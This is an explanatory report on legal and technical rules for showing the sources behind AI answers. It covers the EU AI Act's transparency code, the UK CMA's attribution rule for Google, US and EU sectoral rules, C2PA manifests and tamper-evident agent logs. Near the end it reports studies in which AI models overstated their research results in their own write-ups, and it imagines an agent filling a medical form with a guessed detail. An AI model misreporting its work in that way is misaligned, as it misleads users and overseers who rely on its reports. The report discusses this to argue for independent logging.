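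Companies have good reasons to sign anyway. Reed Smith, another law firm, reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce a fine if they do. Companies that haven't signed must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, so regulators can still investigate signatories.

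The drafters changed the code considerably between the first draft in December 2025 and the final version. The first draft would have required deployers to classify content as either fully AI-generated or AI-assisted. Freshfields reports that the final code dropped this requirement, although the optional icon still comes in versions for generated and modified content. Internal logging, which the first draft required where necessary, became optional. The rules on detection became stricter, and providers now have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each company's tool.

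Under the final code, a deployer that uses the editorial exemption must name the person with editorial responsibility and document how it organises reviews, but it need not record each review. This saves a newspaper a lot of work, but a regulator who doubts whether anyone checked a particular article may find only a description of the usual procedure.

According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed at least one section by 18 November 2026. The 103 signatories of the providers' section included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI or Perplexity. The deployers' section had 219 signatories, including Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

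### Dates and enforcement

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus made one exception, giving providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of generative systems that were already on the market before 2 August. Providers of those systems still had to ensure from 2 August that people were told they were dealing with AI. Deployers don't have to label text they published before that date, but AI-generated text produced earlier and published afterwards needs a label unless an exemption applies.

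The European Commission approved the content of its transparency guidelines on 20 July. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The Commission plans to revise them as regulators and courts gain experience.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office oversees providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

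Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. If the aspirin user complained that the assistant never disclosed it was an AI system, a regulator could investigate under Article 50. A complaint that it gave medical advice without a source would fail, even if the advice caused a heart attack, though other laws might apply.

Enforcement is at an early stage, and the transition period for older systems ended only this week. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, legal researcher Garina (2026) expected much to depend on how the authorities assess compliance.

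### Why regulate origin and not evidence?

The European Commission says that the Article 50 duties are meant to reduce impersonation, deception, manipulation and fraud. For these harms, whether AI made the content often matters most. Someone watching a fake video of a politician taking a bribe mainly needs to know that AI made it, and a list of sources would add little.

Origin is also easier to define and test. A provider knows that its system wrote a text, and the guidelines' main test of a marking method is whether a detector can distinguish the system's output from other content. An inspector could run 1,000 answers through the detector and count the misses without understanding the answers. Grading sources would require people to read the cited pages, and they might disagree, as they could over the lunch claim.

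But Garina shows that origin isn't easy to regulate either. No single marking technique meets all the Act's requirements. Because there are no common benchmarks, providers will at first have to rely largely on their own tests. Regulators must also decide case by case whether a change to content is ordinary editing or a deepfake.

A more serious objection is that knowing an answer came from AI doesn't help people decide whether to believe it. The Commission says telling people they are dealing with AI should help them avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust in the content. A notice might make people more cautious in general, but it appears on good and bad answers alike, so it can't show the aspirin user that the lunch claim deserves more doubt than the heart claim. Labels can even mislead people about accuracy, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues found with AI-made images.

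An AI-origin label under Article 50 shows that AI produced the content, but not how it reached the answer. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compares the EU's guidelines to a teacher who asks pupils to show their work, because an answer without proof is only an assertion. That comparison fits source attribution better than it fits Article 50.

England's Civil Justice Council preferred making a named lawyer responsible for written arguments to imposing a general duty to disclose AI use. The editorial exemption in Article 50(4) follows much the same reasoning, since it drops the label when someone has checked the text and someone is responsible for it. The EU applied this reasoning only to published text, and the Act doesn't require a private answer about medicines to have a source or a person responsible for it.

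The EU's choice therefore makes more sense for images and video than for answers to factual questions. People who open ChatGPT generally know they are using AI, but a link to the FDA paper could change what they do. The Act doesn't rule out a duty to provide that link, because Article 50(6) preserves other transparency duties that EU or national law places on deployers.

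## Which laws and contracts already compel an AI system to show sources?

Several rules outside the AI Act require companies to show sources, but each covers only one company, one kind of advice or the parties to one contract. The most important is a British rule that took effect on 3 December 2026 and covers the AI-written answers in Google's search engine.

### The UK's rule for Google

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designate a powerful technology company as having "strategic market status" and write rules for that company alone. The CMA designated Google for general search in October 2025. Google handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), so most websites need to appear in its results. The CMA worried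 that publishers had too little say over whether Google's AI used the pages they supplied for search, too little information about how it used them, and too little credit when it did.

On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made the Publisher Conduct Requirement, its first rule under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Google must let publishers withhold their content from its AI and give them figures on how users respond to that content. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* also requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and to give users a clear way to reach it. Google must publish an explanation of how it does this and how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of those features.

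The rule applies whenever the person reading the answer is in the UK. A publisher is anyone, anywhere, who makes content available on the web, so the term covers the FDA as well as the BBC.

The attribution duty doesn't cover Google's Gemini assistant. The CMA's definitions separate AI features within search, such as AI Overviews and AI Mode, from "broader generative AI services", which include Gemini. Publishers can withhold their content from both, but Google only has to credit them in search. Suppose the aspirin user lives in Leeds and asks about ibuprofen. If AI Mode answers from the FDA paper, Google must take reasonable steps to credit the paper. If Gemini gives the same answer, this rule doesn't require a link. The rule doesn't apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity at all. These limits suit a rule about Google's power over publishers, but they make little sense for someone deciding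 whether to take ibuprofen.

### What the rule leaves to Google

Google still decides how many links to show, where to put them and what they look like. The rule expressly allows it to consider "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity". The rule sets no minimum for citation precision or recall, and because Google only has to take reasonable steps, one wrong link is not necessarily a breach.

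The duty covers only publishers' content, so some claims need no source. It is easiest to apply when Google has fetched a page and written the answer from it. If the ulcer claim came from the model's training, Google could argue there was no identifiable page to credit. The lunch claim raises a similar problem, since no publisher wrote it.

Google also chooses which sources to show when they disagree. It could credit the FDA and leave out Patient.info's advice against the combination, and the attribution would still be clear and accurate. The reference to source diversity gives Google a reason to show both pages but doesn't require it to.

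Publishers have gained some influence over this choice, but only by withdrawing their pages. If Patient.info withheld its pages, Google could no longer use them to write an AI Overview, and readers of the Overview would be less likely to learn that anyone advised against the combination. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain that Google need not remove content it has already added to its models, so the pages of a publisher who opts out now could still affect what a model recalls, without any credit.

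### The dispute over prominence

The CMA's first proposal, in January 2026, would have required "sufficient" attribution. Its draft notes tied this to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Many publishers found the proposal too weak. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the final decision, lists the BBC, the *Financial Times* and the Guardian Media Group among those who asked for more direction. It also records respondents' proposals that attribution should be "prominent" or meet a minimum standard.

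Google replied that no attribution rule was necessary because it already had an incentive to credit publishers. It argued that the new opt-out would strengthen that incentive, since publishers who felt badly treated could leave. It also warned that the proposal could make search worse and bring publishers fewer clicks. Its most specific objection was that the contribution test might force it to show dozens of potentially irrelevant or unreliable sources, because it is so hard to determine which pages contributed significantly to an answer.

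The CMA gave each side part of what it wanted. It kept the attribution duty because AI search is changing quickly and Google is so large, but it declined to require that attribution be prominent. It reasoned that people can reasonably disagree about the best design, and that detailed instructions could harm users or hold back new ideas. It replaced "sufficient" with the current wording about clear and accurate attribution and a clear route to the source. It also dropped the "significant contribution" test because it accepted that the term was ambiguous and the technical problem was real.

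Google was right to object to the contribution test, because methods for tracing an answer to its causes disagree with one another, and a company forced to apply one would probably list every page that might have mattered. But that objection doesn't apply to a rule about supporting sources, an option the final decision doesn't discuss. The decision no longer includes the contribution test, yet it still describes the benefit to users as understanding "what sources informed an AI generated response", which refers to contribution rather than support.

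The argument from incentives is weaker. The threat of withdrawal gives Google a reason to please publishers, but publishers mostly want visits and recognition. A publisher may be content with a link that brings visitors even if the linked page doesn't support the sentence beside it. The prospect of losing traffic also limits the threat, since Google warned when it announced the opt-out that sites using it would get no traffic from the AI features.

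Google's current guide for site owners already describes AI answers with "prominent, clickable links to relevant web pages that support the information", but Google can change this product description at any time. If the CMA had adopted the publishers' word, "prominent", Google would have found it harder to defend hiding links behind a small icon. Under the final wording, Google could argue that such a link was still clear, and the CMA would have to decide whether it agreed.

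### Corrections and accuracy

Some publishers also wanted a formal way to complain when Google credited them with something they hadn't published, or credited someone else with their work. The CMA refused because Google's index covers several billion websites, and the regulator thought handling complaints from even a modest share of them would be more onerous than necessary. It pointed instead to Google's existing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and to a publisher's right to withdraw the affected pages.

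Neither the buttons nor withdrawing a page is much of a remedy. The CMA acknowledges that publishers can't see what Google learns from the buttons. Withdrawing a page penalises the publisher for Google's mistake, and Google itself told the CMA that page-level opt-outs would not fix systemic errors, because its answers vary from one occasion to the next. The page-level control isn't due until 3 March 2027, though publishers should already be able to withdraw a whole directory of a site.

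According to the CMA's summary for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement*, Google must publish information on how to flag inaccurate or missing attribution. However, there is no deadline for a reply and no right to a correction.

The CMA also removed a reference to "factuality metrics" from its draft notes after Google objected that these would reveal sensitive information to competitors and help people manipulate its systems. The CMA reasoned that readers could not compare Google with rivals who published nothing, and that it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. Google must describe how it measures factual accuracy, but it doesn't have to publish the results.

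### How the CMA will know whether Google complies

Google must appoint a nominated officer to monitor its compliance and sign off its reports. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out what the reports must contain. On attribution, each report must describe Google's approach in detail, list any changes to it, and include every version of the public explanation. Google must also say how far it followed the CMA's interpretative notes, from which it may depart if it can show that it complies in another way. The report must also give the methods and results of any compliance audit, along with any complaints from outsiders and what Google did about them.

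The first report is due on 3 January 2027, the second on 3 July 2027, and later reports are due annually. The CMA will receive the full reports and expects to make Google publish a summary or a version without confidential material.

Several publishers had asked for an initial independent audit as a baseline for later reports. Google called third-party auditing inefficient and disproportionate, and the CMA decided not to require it for now. It can still commission an outside expert or open an investigation if it has concerns. Under the 2024 Act, it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching a conduct requirement, and people who suffer a loss because of a breach can sue.

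The measures of success are a greater worry than the reporting timetable. The CMA suggests it may judge whether the attribution duty is working by looking at how often AI answers include links, how many links they include, and whether users trust them. All of these could improve while the sources got worse. Counting links doesn't test whether the pages support the claims, and Li and Aral found that links can raise trust even when some are broken or irrelevant. The CMA would learn far more by sampling health answers and reading the cited pages. It already has the power to collect the information it would need.

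### What Google has changed

Google has made several changes in 2026, some of them before the rule existed. In February, some AI Overviews appeared with no links at all. A Google vice-president told the person who had noticed that it was a bug and engineers were fixing it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Bug Removes Links & Citations* (2026). Google's treatment of the missing links as a fault supports its claim that it wants to show links, although an outsider had to point out the fault in public.

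In May, Google began placing more links directly beside the text they relate to. It also added previews that show a website's name or a page's title when a desktop user points at a link (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). Budaraju, a Google vice-president, writes that people may hesitate to click when they don't know where a link leads. But previews might discourage some readers from clicking, since participants in He and Liu's experiment opened the fewest sources when the layout used pop-up cards. In October, Google made links clearer and added more context about sources (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*).

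Google announced the opt-out on the day the CMA imposed its rule. *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* described a test, starting with some UK sites, of a switch in Search Console, Google's reporting tool for people who run websites. A site that uses the switch stays in ordinary search, and Google promised not to treat the choice as a ranking signal there. The switch and new reports on AI features were available worldwide by 31 August, according to DesignRush, though the reports didn't yet show whether anyone had clicked.

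Google supplied the missing figures on 1 December, two days before the deadline. Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that site owners everywhere can now see clicks from AI features and the share of appearances that led to a click. For privacy reasons, Google groups the searches by topic instead of revealing individual queries. It also announced that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than from search overall. The other half do not, and a click-through rate can't show how many visits a site has lost because people read the summary and stopped.

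The most relevant addition for readers is Google's November document, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. It covers how Google chooses pages to link to, how it checks answers and links, and what publishers can do about misattribution, much as the CMA's notes had asked. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) presented it to site owners as a guide to how Google picks its links.

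It is hard to say how much of this the CMA caused. Google's June announcement mentions working with the regulator, and testing the opt-out first in the UK is consistent with that. The CMA asked for click data in its rule, and Google provided it worldwide when it could have limited it to the UK. The link changes are harder to attribute to the rule, because Google announced the May redesign four weeks before the CMA's decision. At that point it already had the draft rule, but it also had commercial reasons to act.

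### Software that advises clinicians

American law takes a different approach to medical software. It doesn't order anyone to show sources, but it offers a way out of regulation to those who let clinicians see the grounds for the software's advice. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

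- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, for example about a patient or from clinical studies.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

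The FDA explained how it reads these conditions in nonbinding guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. It recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, what information it used, how its method works in outline, and what is missing or uncertain. Under the 2022 version, the FDA treated software that gave a single recommendation, not a list of options, as falling outside the exemption. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

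The condition on independent review requires more than a link. Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses a drug-interaction warning tool that recommends taking ibuprofen at noon. A link to the FDA paper would help, but the pharmacist would also need to know that the recommendation was based on an uncoated aspirin taken at eight. With both, the pharmacist could reach a conclusion without trusting the tool. This condition is harder to meet with a large language model, because nobody can fully explain how it arrived at its wording. The developer can show the documents and patient details the model used, but that may not be enough to meet the condition.

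This rule mostly does not apply to general assistants. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use, and a company that offers an assistant for everything from recipes to tax returns can say it is not selling a medical product. That argument would weaken if the company advertised the assistant for choosing treatments.

Even then, the exemption would not help the aspirin user, because it covers only advice to professionals. Software that recommends treatment to patients can't qualify, however good the sources it shows. It may be a medical device, or the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules because the risk is low. The law therefore gives a company a strong reason to show its evidence to pharmacists, who could probably find it anyway, but no comparable reason to show it to their customers.

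### Investment recommendations

EU law directly requires people who give financial advice to the public to name their sources. The Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who produces or spreads investment recommendations to present information objectively. Under a supplementary law, Delegated Regulation 2016/958, whoever produces a recommendation must clearly and prominently indicate all material sources. They must also distinguish facts from interpretations, estimates and opinions, say so if there is doubt about a source's reliability, label forecasts, and state the assumptions behind them. A regulator can ask them to substantiate the recommendation afterwards.

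This is close to what the aspirin user needs. If the same duties applied to medicines, the assistant would have to mark the lunch claim as its own inference and state its assumption that the aspirin was uncoated. The regulation also makes a sensible exception for short formats. If the full details would be disproportionately long, whoever makes the recommendation can instead state in it where people can find them directly, easily and free of charge. A company could meet that condition with a panel that opens from a button.

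Whether the rule applies to an AI assistant depends on who issues its output and to whom. If a bank in Dublin uses a model to write a note recommending shares in a drug company and posts it on its website, the bank has produced a recommendation for the public and must indicate the sources, whatever software it used.

Someone might instead ask ChatGPT in private whether to buy the same shares. The regulation covers recommendations "intended for distribution channels or for the public", and a reply to one person doesn't fit that description well. The definition was written with analysts and journalists in mind, though one could argue that a company whose system gives similar tips to a million people is in effect addressing the public. If the company isn't in the investment business, its output also counts only if it directly proposes a particular investment decision, so "Buy these shares" would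 qualify but a general discussion of the shares' prospects would not. Other financial rules may apply if an answer amounts to personal investment advice.

The duty can also fall on the user. A person who copies the assistant's tip into a public post may have produced or spread a recommendation, and would then need to indicate the material sources. If the assistant answered from memory, the user has no sources to indicate and would have to research the tip from scratch to comply.

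### Terms for developers who buy search

Contracts often require visible sources where the law doesn't. A company that builds a product on another company's model usually buys web search along with it, and the seller's terms may govern how the product displays the results.

In the documentation for its web search tool, OpenAI tells developers to make inline citations clearly visible and clickable when they show users information from the web. Anthropic requires developers to cite the original source when they show Claude's search-based answers directly to users. If developers first rewrite an answer or combine it with other material, Anthropic leaves the form of citation to them and their legal advisers.

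The terms for using Google Search through the Gemini API serve Google's interest in traffic. Developers must display Google's suggested searches alongside the answer, and pressing one takes the user to Google before any publisher gets a visit. The suggestions may help someone who wants to look further, but they aren't evidence for anything in the answer.

All these duties apply only when the system searches. If the pharmacy chain instructs the model to prefer answering from memory, the answers it gives that way have no search results to cite and don't breach the contract. Contracts like these could therefore discourage searching slightly more than the search fees already do.

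The user isn't a party to the contract and normally can't enforce it. The provider could suspend a developer who hides the links, but it would be acting against its own paying customer, and it may never see the finished interface. These terms are more precise than the UK rule, since anybody can check whether a link is visible and clickable, but nobody has a strong reason to check.

### Publisher deals

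AI companies have also promised credit to particular publishers in return for their content. OpenAI and the German publisher Axel Springer said when they announced their partnership in December 2023 that ChatGPT's answers would include attribution and links to full articles. OpenAI's agreement with the *Financial Times*, announced in April 2024, provided for attributed summaries and quotations with links. The full contracts are generally confidential, so outsiders know little about how large a link must be or what happens if one is missing.

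A publisher with a contract is much better placed to enforce attribution than a reader, because it knows its own articles, employs lawyers and can threaten to end the deal. But it will enforce attribution only for its own articles. If ChatGPT answered the question about ibuprofen from the FDA paper, a contract with Axel Springer would be irrelevant.

Deals with publishers might distort the choice of sources. A company that has paid for one publisher's health coverage has a reason to have its assistant use it, even when a free page from a regulator would be more suitable. Readers can't tell from a link whether money influenced its selection. An attribution rule could require companies to disclose when it did, as newspapers do with sponsored articles.

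The UK requirement may lead to more of these contracts. The CMA hopes that the power to withhold content will strengthen publishers when they negotiate with Google, and it plans to monitor the resulting deals. The CMA's notes allow Google to bargain with publishers over whether they use the opt-out. Large publishers are likely to gain most, because Google would lose little if a small site about heart medicines opted out.

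### Licences that require credit

Authors who can't negotiate with an AI company can attach conditions to their work in advance. Most Creative Commons licences let anyone reuse a work if they credit its creator. Under the common CC BY 4.0 licence, a person who shares the material must keep the creator's name and copyright notice if supplied, link to the source where practicable, identify the licence and say whether they changed anything. They can do this in any reasonable way that suits the medium, so a link to a page with the details may be enough. Someone who breaks these conditions loses the licence automatically, but gets it back by fixing the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

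The licence matters only when the reuse would otherwise need permission under copyright law. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts. An assistant would normally have to give credit if it reproduced several paragraphs of Wikipedia's article on aspirin, which is under a similar licence, but not if it wrote in its own words that aspirin and ibuprofen together raise the risk of ulcers. Exceptions in copyright law, such as fair use in the United States, may also allow some copying without credit. Whether training a model on a licensed work triggers the licence's conditions is disputed, and courts in different countries may answer differently.

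This can work against readers. The FDA paper is the best evidence for the timing claim, but as a US government work it generally has no copyright protection in the United States. No licence could therefore require an assistant to credit it, though a poem in the same answer might need a full credit line.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What triggers it | Whom it mainly protects | What it requires | What can happen after a breach |
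|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK requirement for Google | Publishers' content in AI search features seen by people in the UK | Publishers, and readers to a lesser extent | Reasonable steps towards clear, accurate attribution and access | Investigation, a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or a civil claim |
| US clinical software exemption | A developer wants its software to stay outside device regulation | Clinicians and their patients | A clinician can independently review the basis of the advice | The software may count as a device and need to meet the FDA's rules |
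| EU investment rules | Someone produces a recommendation for the public | Investors | Clear and prominent indication of all material sources | Action by a national regulator, including a fine |
| Search-tool terms | A developer shows users answers based on the provider's search | The provider, websites and users | Usually visible citations or links | Loss of access to the service |
| Publisher deals | An AI company uses a partner's content | The publisher | Whatever the parties agreed, often credit and a link | A contract claim or the end of the deal |
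| Creative Commons licences | Sharing protected material in a way that needs permission | The author | Reasonable credit, with details of the licence and any changes | Loss of the licence and a possible copyright claim |

The rules with the best standards for readers apply in the narrowest circumstances. The investment rules separate facts from inferences, and the clinical exemption depends on whether a person could reach a decision without relying mainly on the software. Either standard would expose the weakness in the lunch claim, but they don't normally apply when an ordinary person asks a general assistant a question.

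The UK requirement reaches far more people than the other rules because it covers a search engine that most of the country uses, and it carries by far the largest possible fine. But its standard is so open that how the CMA interprets "clearly" and "accurately" may matter more than the size of the fine. If the CMA counts links, Google can comply by adding more. If it checks whether the linked pages support the claims, the aspirin user in Leeds could get better evidence from AI Mode than any of the other rules would provide, though only by asking in Google Search rather than Gemini.

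## What record lets someone check an assistant's sources later?

If the company kept a record of how its system produced an answer, someone may be able to check that answer later even if it showed no sources. Without a record, even an answer with ten links may not be checkable. Suppose the aspirin user has a second heart attack five months after asking about ibuprofen. The user remembers the advice about lunch but has deleted the conversation. A lawyer who wants to know where that advice came from needs a record, whether or not the answer included links.

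A company can attach a record of an assistant's sources to the content or keep the record in its own files. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed history to the content. It suits images, video and audio much better than chat answers.

### How C2PA records the history of an image

In C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), the record is a manifest, also called a Content Credential, made up of assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are statements about a file, such as when a program created it. The claim lists the assertions and ties them to the file, and the signature protects the claim.

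A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, ties the manifest to the file. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly make a second image with the same hash.

Suppose a designer at the pharmacy chain uses an AI image generator to illustrate an article about painkillers. The designer types a prompt and uploads a photograph for the generator to imitate. Following the guidance in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper on version 2.4 of the standard, the generator would:

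1. Write an assertion that it created the image, with the time, its own name and version, and a code meaning that a trained model made the content.
2. Record the prompt and the photograph as "ingredients" with the relationship "inputTo", which means that they were inputs to a process that led to the image.
3. Compute the hash of the image and store it in another assertion.
4. List all these assertions in a claim and sign it with the generator's private key.
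5. Embed the finished manifest in the image file.

If the designer then crops the picture in an editing program that supports C2PA, the program adds a second manifest that records the crop and lists the original image as an ingredient with the relationship "parentOf". The program also copies the first manifest into the new file, so the history can go back through many versions.

The older parts of that history are harder to verify. Anyone can recompute the hash of the cropped image, but not the hash of the original, because the file no longer contains it. The editing program therefore checks the original when the designer opens it and records the result, which later viewers have to trust.

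### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file or its manifest since signing. If the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list, it also identifies the signer, normally the company that makes the software or camera rather than the person using it.

A valid signature doesn't show that the content is correct. According to C2PA's explainer, a file's history can't settle whether its content is true. If an assistant signed its answer about aspirin and ibuprofen, the signature would be equally valid whether or not the user had coated tablets. The signed assertions can also be false. A provider could list the FDA paper as an input when the model had never received it, and the signature would prove only that the provider had made that statement.

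A manifest can also leave things out. The specification strongly encourages software makers to let creators control whether certain provenance data goes in, and allows people to redact some assertions later. This protects, for example, someone who films police violence and doesn't want to reveal their identity. But a page's absence from a manifest therefore doesn't prove the model never read it.

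Even so, a signature would help the aspirin user. A screenshot is easy to fake, so a provider could deny that its assistant ever mentioned lunch. If the answer carried the provider's valid signature, the provider could not plausibly do that unless somebody had stolen the signing key.

### How many files keep their credentials?

The C2PA coalition reports that major platforms have features built on Content Credentials that let millions of users attach provenance information to their media. But that figure doesn't measure how many of them do so, or how many viewers ever see the credentials.

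The situation looks much worse for viewers. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it wasn't real. One video is a small test, but the platforms were among the largest in the world.

Credentials are also easy to lose. Platforms often compress uploaded images, which can remove the manifest, and a screenshot creates a new file without one. C2PA's remedy is a "soft binding", either an invisible watermark in the content or a fingerprint computed from it. Software can use either to find a copy of the manifest in an online repository. This works only if somebody put a copy there and the platform or viewer looks for it.

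### Can a chat answer carry a manifest?

Chat text has no file to hold a manifest. Version 2.4 offers three other places to put one, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the notes for a software library. A web page can hold the manifest in its HTML, and a structured document such as a program can hold it in a comment. In plain text, the software hides it among the visible letters.

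The hidden version uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally adjust the appearance of the character before them. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 variation selectors. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte. A 5,000-byte manifest would therefore add at least 5,000 invisible characters to an answer that might have only 600 visible ones.

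Some of the people who maintain Unicode criticize this method. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for Unicode's technical committee, point out that C2PA uses the characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules. The committee had already shown little enthusiasm for a proposal for invisible characters declaring AI use, partly because such characters can interfere with searching and displaying text. Constable and Hadley accept that C2PA's design makes this interference unlikely, and suspect that the EU's duty to mark AI-generated text created some of the urgency. Even its supporters treat the method as a last resort, and Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another library, advises using it only where no other method is feasible.

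Copying causes a more practical problem. The hidden characters should survive copy and paste, but the check covers the whole text. Under version 2.3 of the specification, the checking software removes the hidden manifest, hashes the remaining text, and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. If the aspirin user copies only the sentence about lunch, either the manifest is missing or the hash doesn't match. If the hash doesn't match, the software must reject the manifest and should, if possible, report that the text looks like part of a longer signed text. The check can also fail if the user pastes the full answer into an email and the software checks the whole email, because the greeting changes the hash.

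Rejecting fragments is sensible because someone could quote the lunch claim and leave out the warning about coated tablets that followed it. But people usually forward only the sentence they find useful, so the user's brother would typically receive text without a working record.

The provider could instead keep the manifest in a repository, as C2PA's implementation guidance recommends for formats that can't hold one, and end the answer with a short link to it. A user could easily delete the link, but it would still work if they copied it with only one sentence of the answer.

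### Can an ingredient stand for a web page?

C2PA's definition covers anything used as input to a process that led to the content, although its examples for AI models are mostly prompts, reference images and settings, not web pages that an assistant has consulted. C2PA's *Content Credentials* also lets an ingredient point to outside data by giving its web address and hash. An assistant could therefore list the FDA paper as an ingredient of its answer.

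A manifest can hold nearly everything a careful footnote would contain. The white paper explains how to record that only part of an ingredient is relevant, and how to mark the part of a document that an action changed. In principle, a manifest could connect the timing claim to the FDA's paragraph on timing.

The hash is less useful for a web page than for a photograph. It can prove that a saved copy matches what the assistant fetched, but it can't recreate the page if nobody saved it. Many pages also contain advertisements or dates that change with every visit, so the hash of a page fetched a minute later might not match even if the medical advice was identical. Saving and hashing the text that the software gave to the model would be better. The manifest could include that text, but ten pages of it would make the file very large, and publishers might object to the copying.

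A C2PA ingredient also records only that something was an input, not that it caused a particular claim. If the software found a page only after the model had written the answer, listing that page as an ingredient would be false. C2PA leaves it to whoever signs the manifest to avoid such mistakes.

### What an assistant that acts should record

A manifest describes a finished piece of content. An assistant that books appointments or submits forms may leave no such content for the user to keep, and its mistakes can affect people who never spoke to it. Checking what it did requires a log, which records events in the order they happened.

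Suppose the aspirin user asks an assistant to find a clinic for the sore back, book an appointment and fill in the clinic's medical form. The user has mentioned taking low-dose aspirin, but not whether the tablets are coated. When the form asks for details, the assistant writes "low-dose aspirin, uncoated". A doctor reads the form and recommends ibuprofen at lunchtime. The assistant's guess is now in a medical record, where it looks like something the patient reported.

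A useful log of this task might look like this:

| Time | What the software records | What someone could find out later |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | The user's request and the version of the model | What the user asked for, and which system responded |
| 10:02:15 | The address and saved text of each page fetched | What the clinic's page contained that morning |
| 10:02:19 | The passages that reached the model after any filtering | Whether the model received the form's instructions |
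| 10:02:31 | The completed form, with the origin of each entry | That nobody told the assistant the aspirin was uncoated |
| 10:03:40 | The approval screen as the user saw it, and the button pressed | Whether the user had a fair chance to notice the guess |
| 10:03:42 | The data sent to the clinic and the clinic's reply | What the doctor received, and whether the booking succeeded |

The origin of each entry is the hardest part to record automatically. Software can easily recognise text that the user typed or that it copied from a document, and it could treat everything else as the model's own work. This would catch "uncoated" but also flag harmless rephrasing.

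The approval entry matters because companies may use it to shift blame onto the user. If the screen showed only "Send form to clinic?", the user approved sending a form, not the word "uncoated". A log that records only "user approved at 10:03:40" would make the user look more responsible than they were.

No one can tell from a log alone, even a perfect one, which passage caused a claim. The company can test whether a particular passage did by running the model again without it, but this requires the saved text and the same version of the model.

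### Why the model shouldn't write its own log

Asking the assistant for a report at the end of the task would be simpler, but the model would generate that report too, so it could contain the same guess about the tablets. If the model wrongly attributes to the user its guess that the aspirin was uncoated, the report will probably repeat the error.

Models have given misleading accounts of much larger tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups, so a reader with only the write-ups would have overrated the work.

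*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a similar test, in which AI agents spent six days on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. According to R&D World, reviewers complained of unsupported conclusions, and one thought the results were clearly the product of "post hoc choices". The researchers who ran the test published the agents' logs, so outsiders can compare the agents' papers with what the agents did.

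Neither study tested whether agents misreport which web pages they open, and booking an appointment is far easier than doing research. Even if an agent's report on a simple task is usually accurate, an investigator needs the log mainly for the unusual cases where something went wrong, when the agent's report is least trustworthy.

The software around the model should write the log. To fetch a page or submit a form, the model has to send a request to that software, which can record the request and the result without relying on the model. The log should be stored where the model can't edit it. If the model writes and runs its own programs, as Claude does when it filters search results, the log also has to cover what those programs did.

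The company could still alter the log after a complaint. A chain of hashes makes this easier to detect:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the latest entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash from the previous step, and H is the function that computes a new hash from both. If someone changes the third entry, the third hash and every later one no longer match. The company could recompute the entire chain to hide the change, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an independent time-stamping service. An auditor could then compare the company's log with the hash the service received. This comparison can reveal later changes to the entries, but not events that the software never logged.

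### Who may see the log, and for how long?

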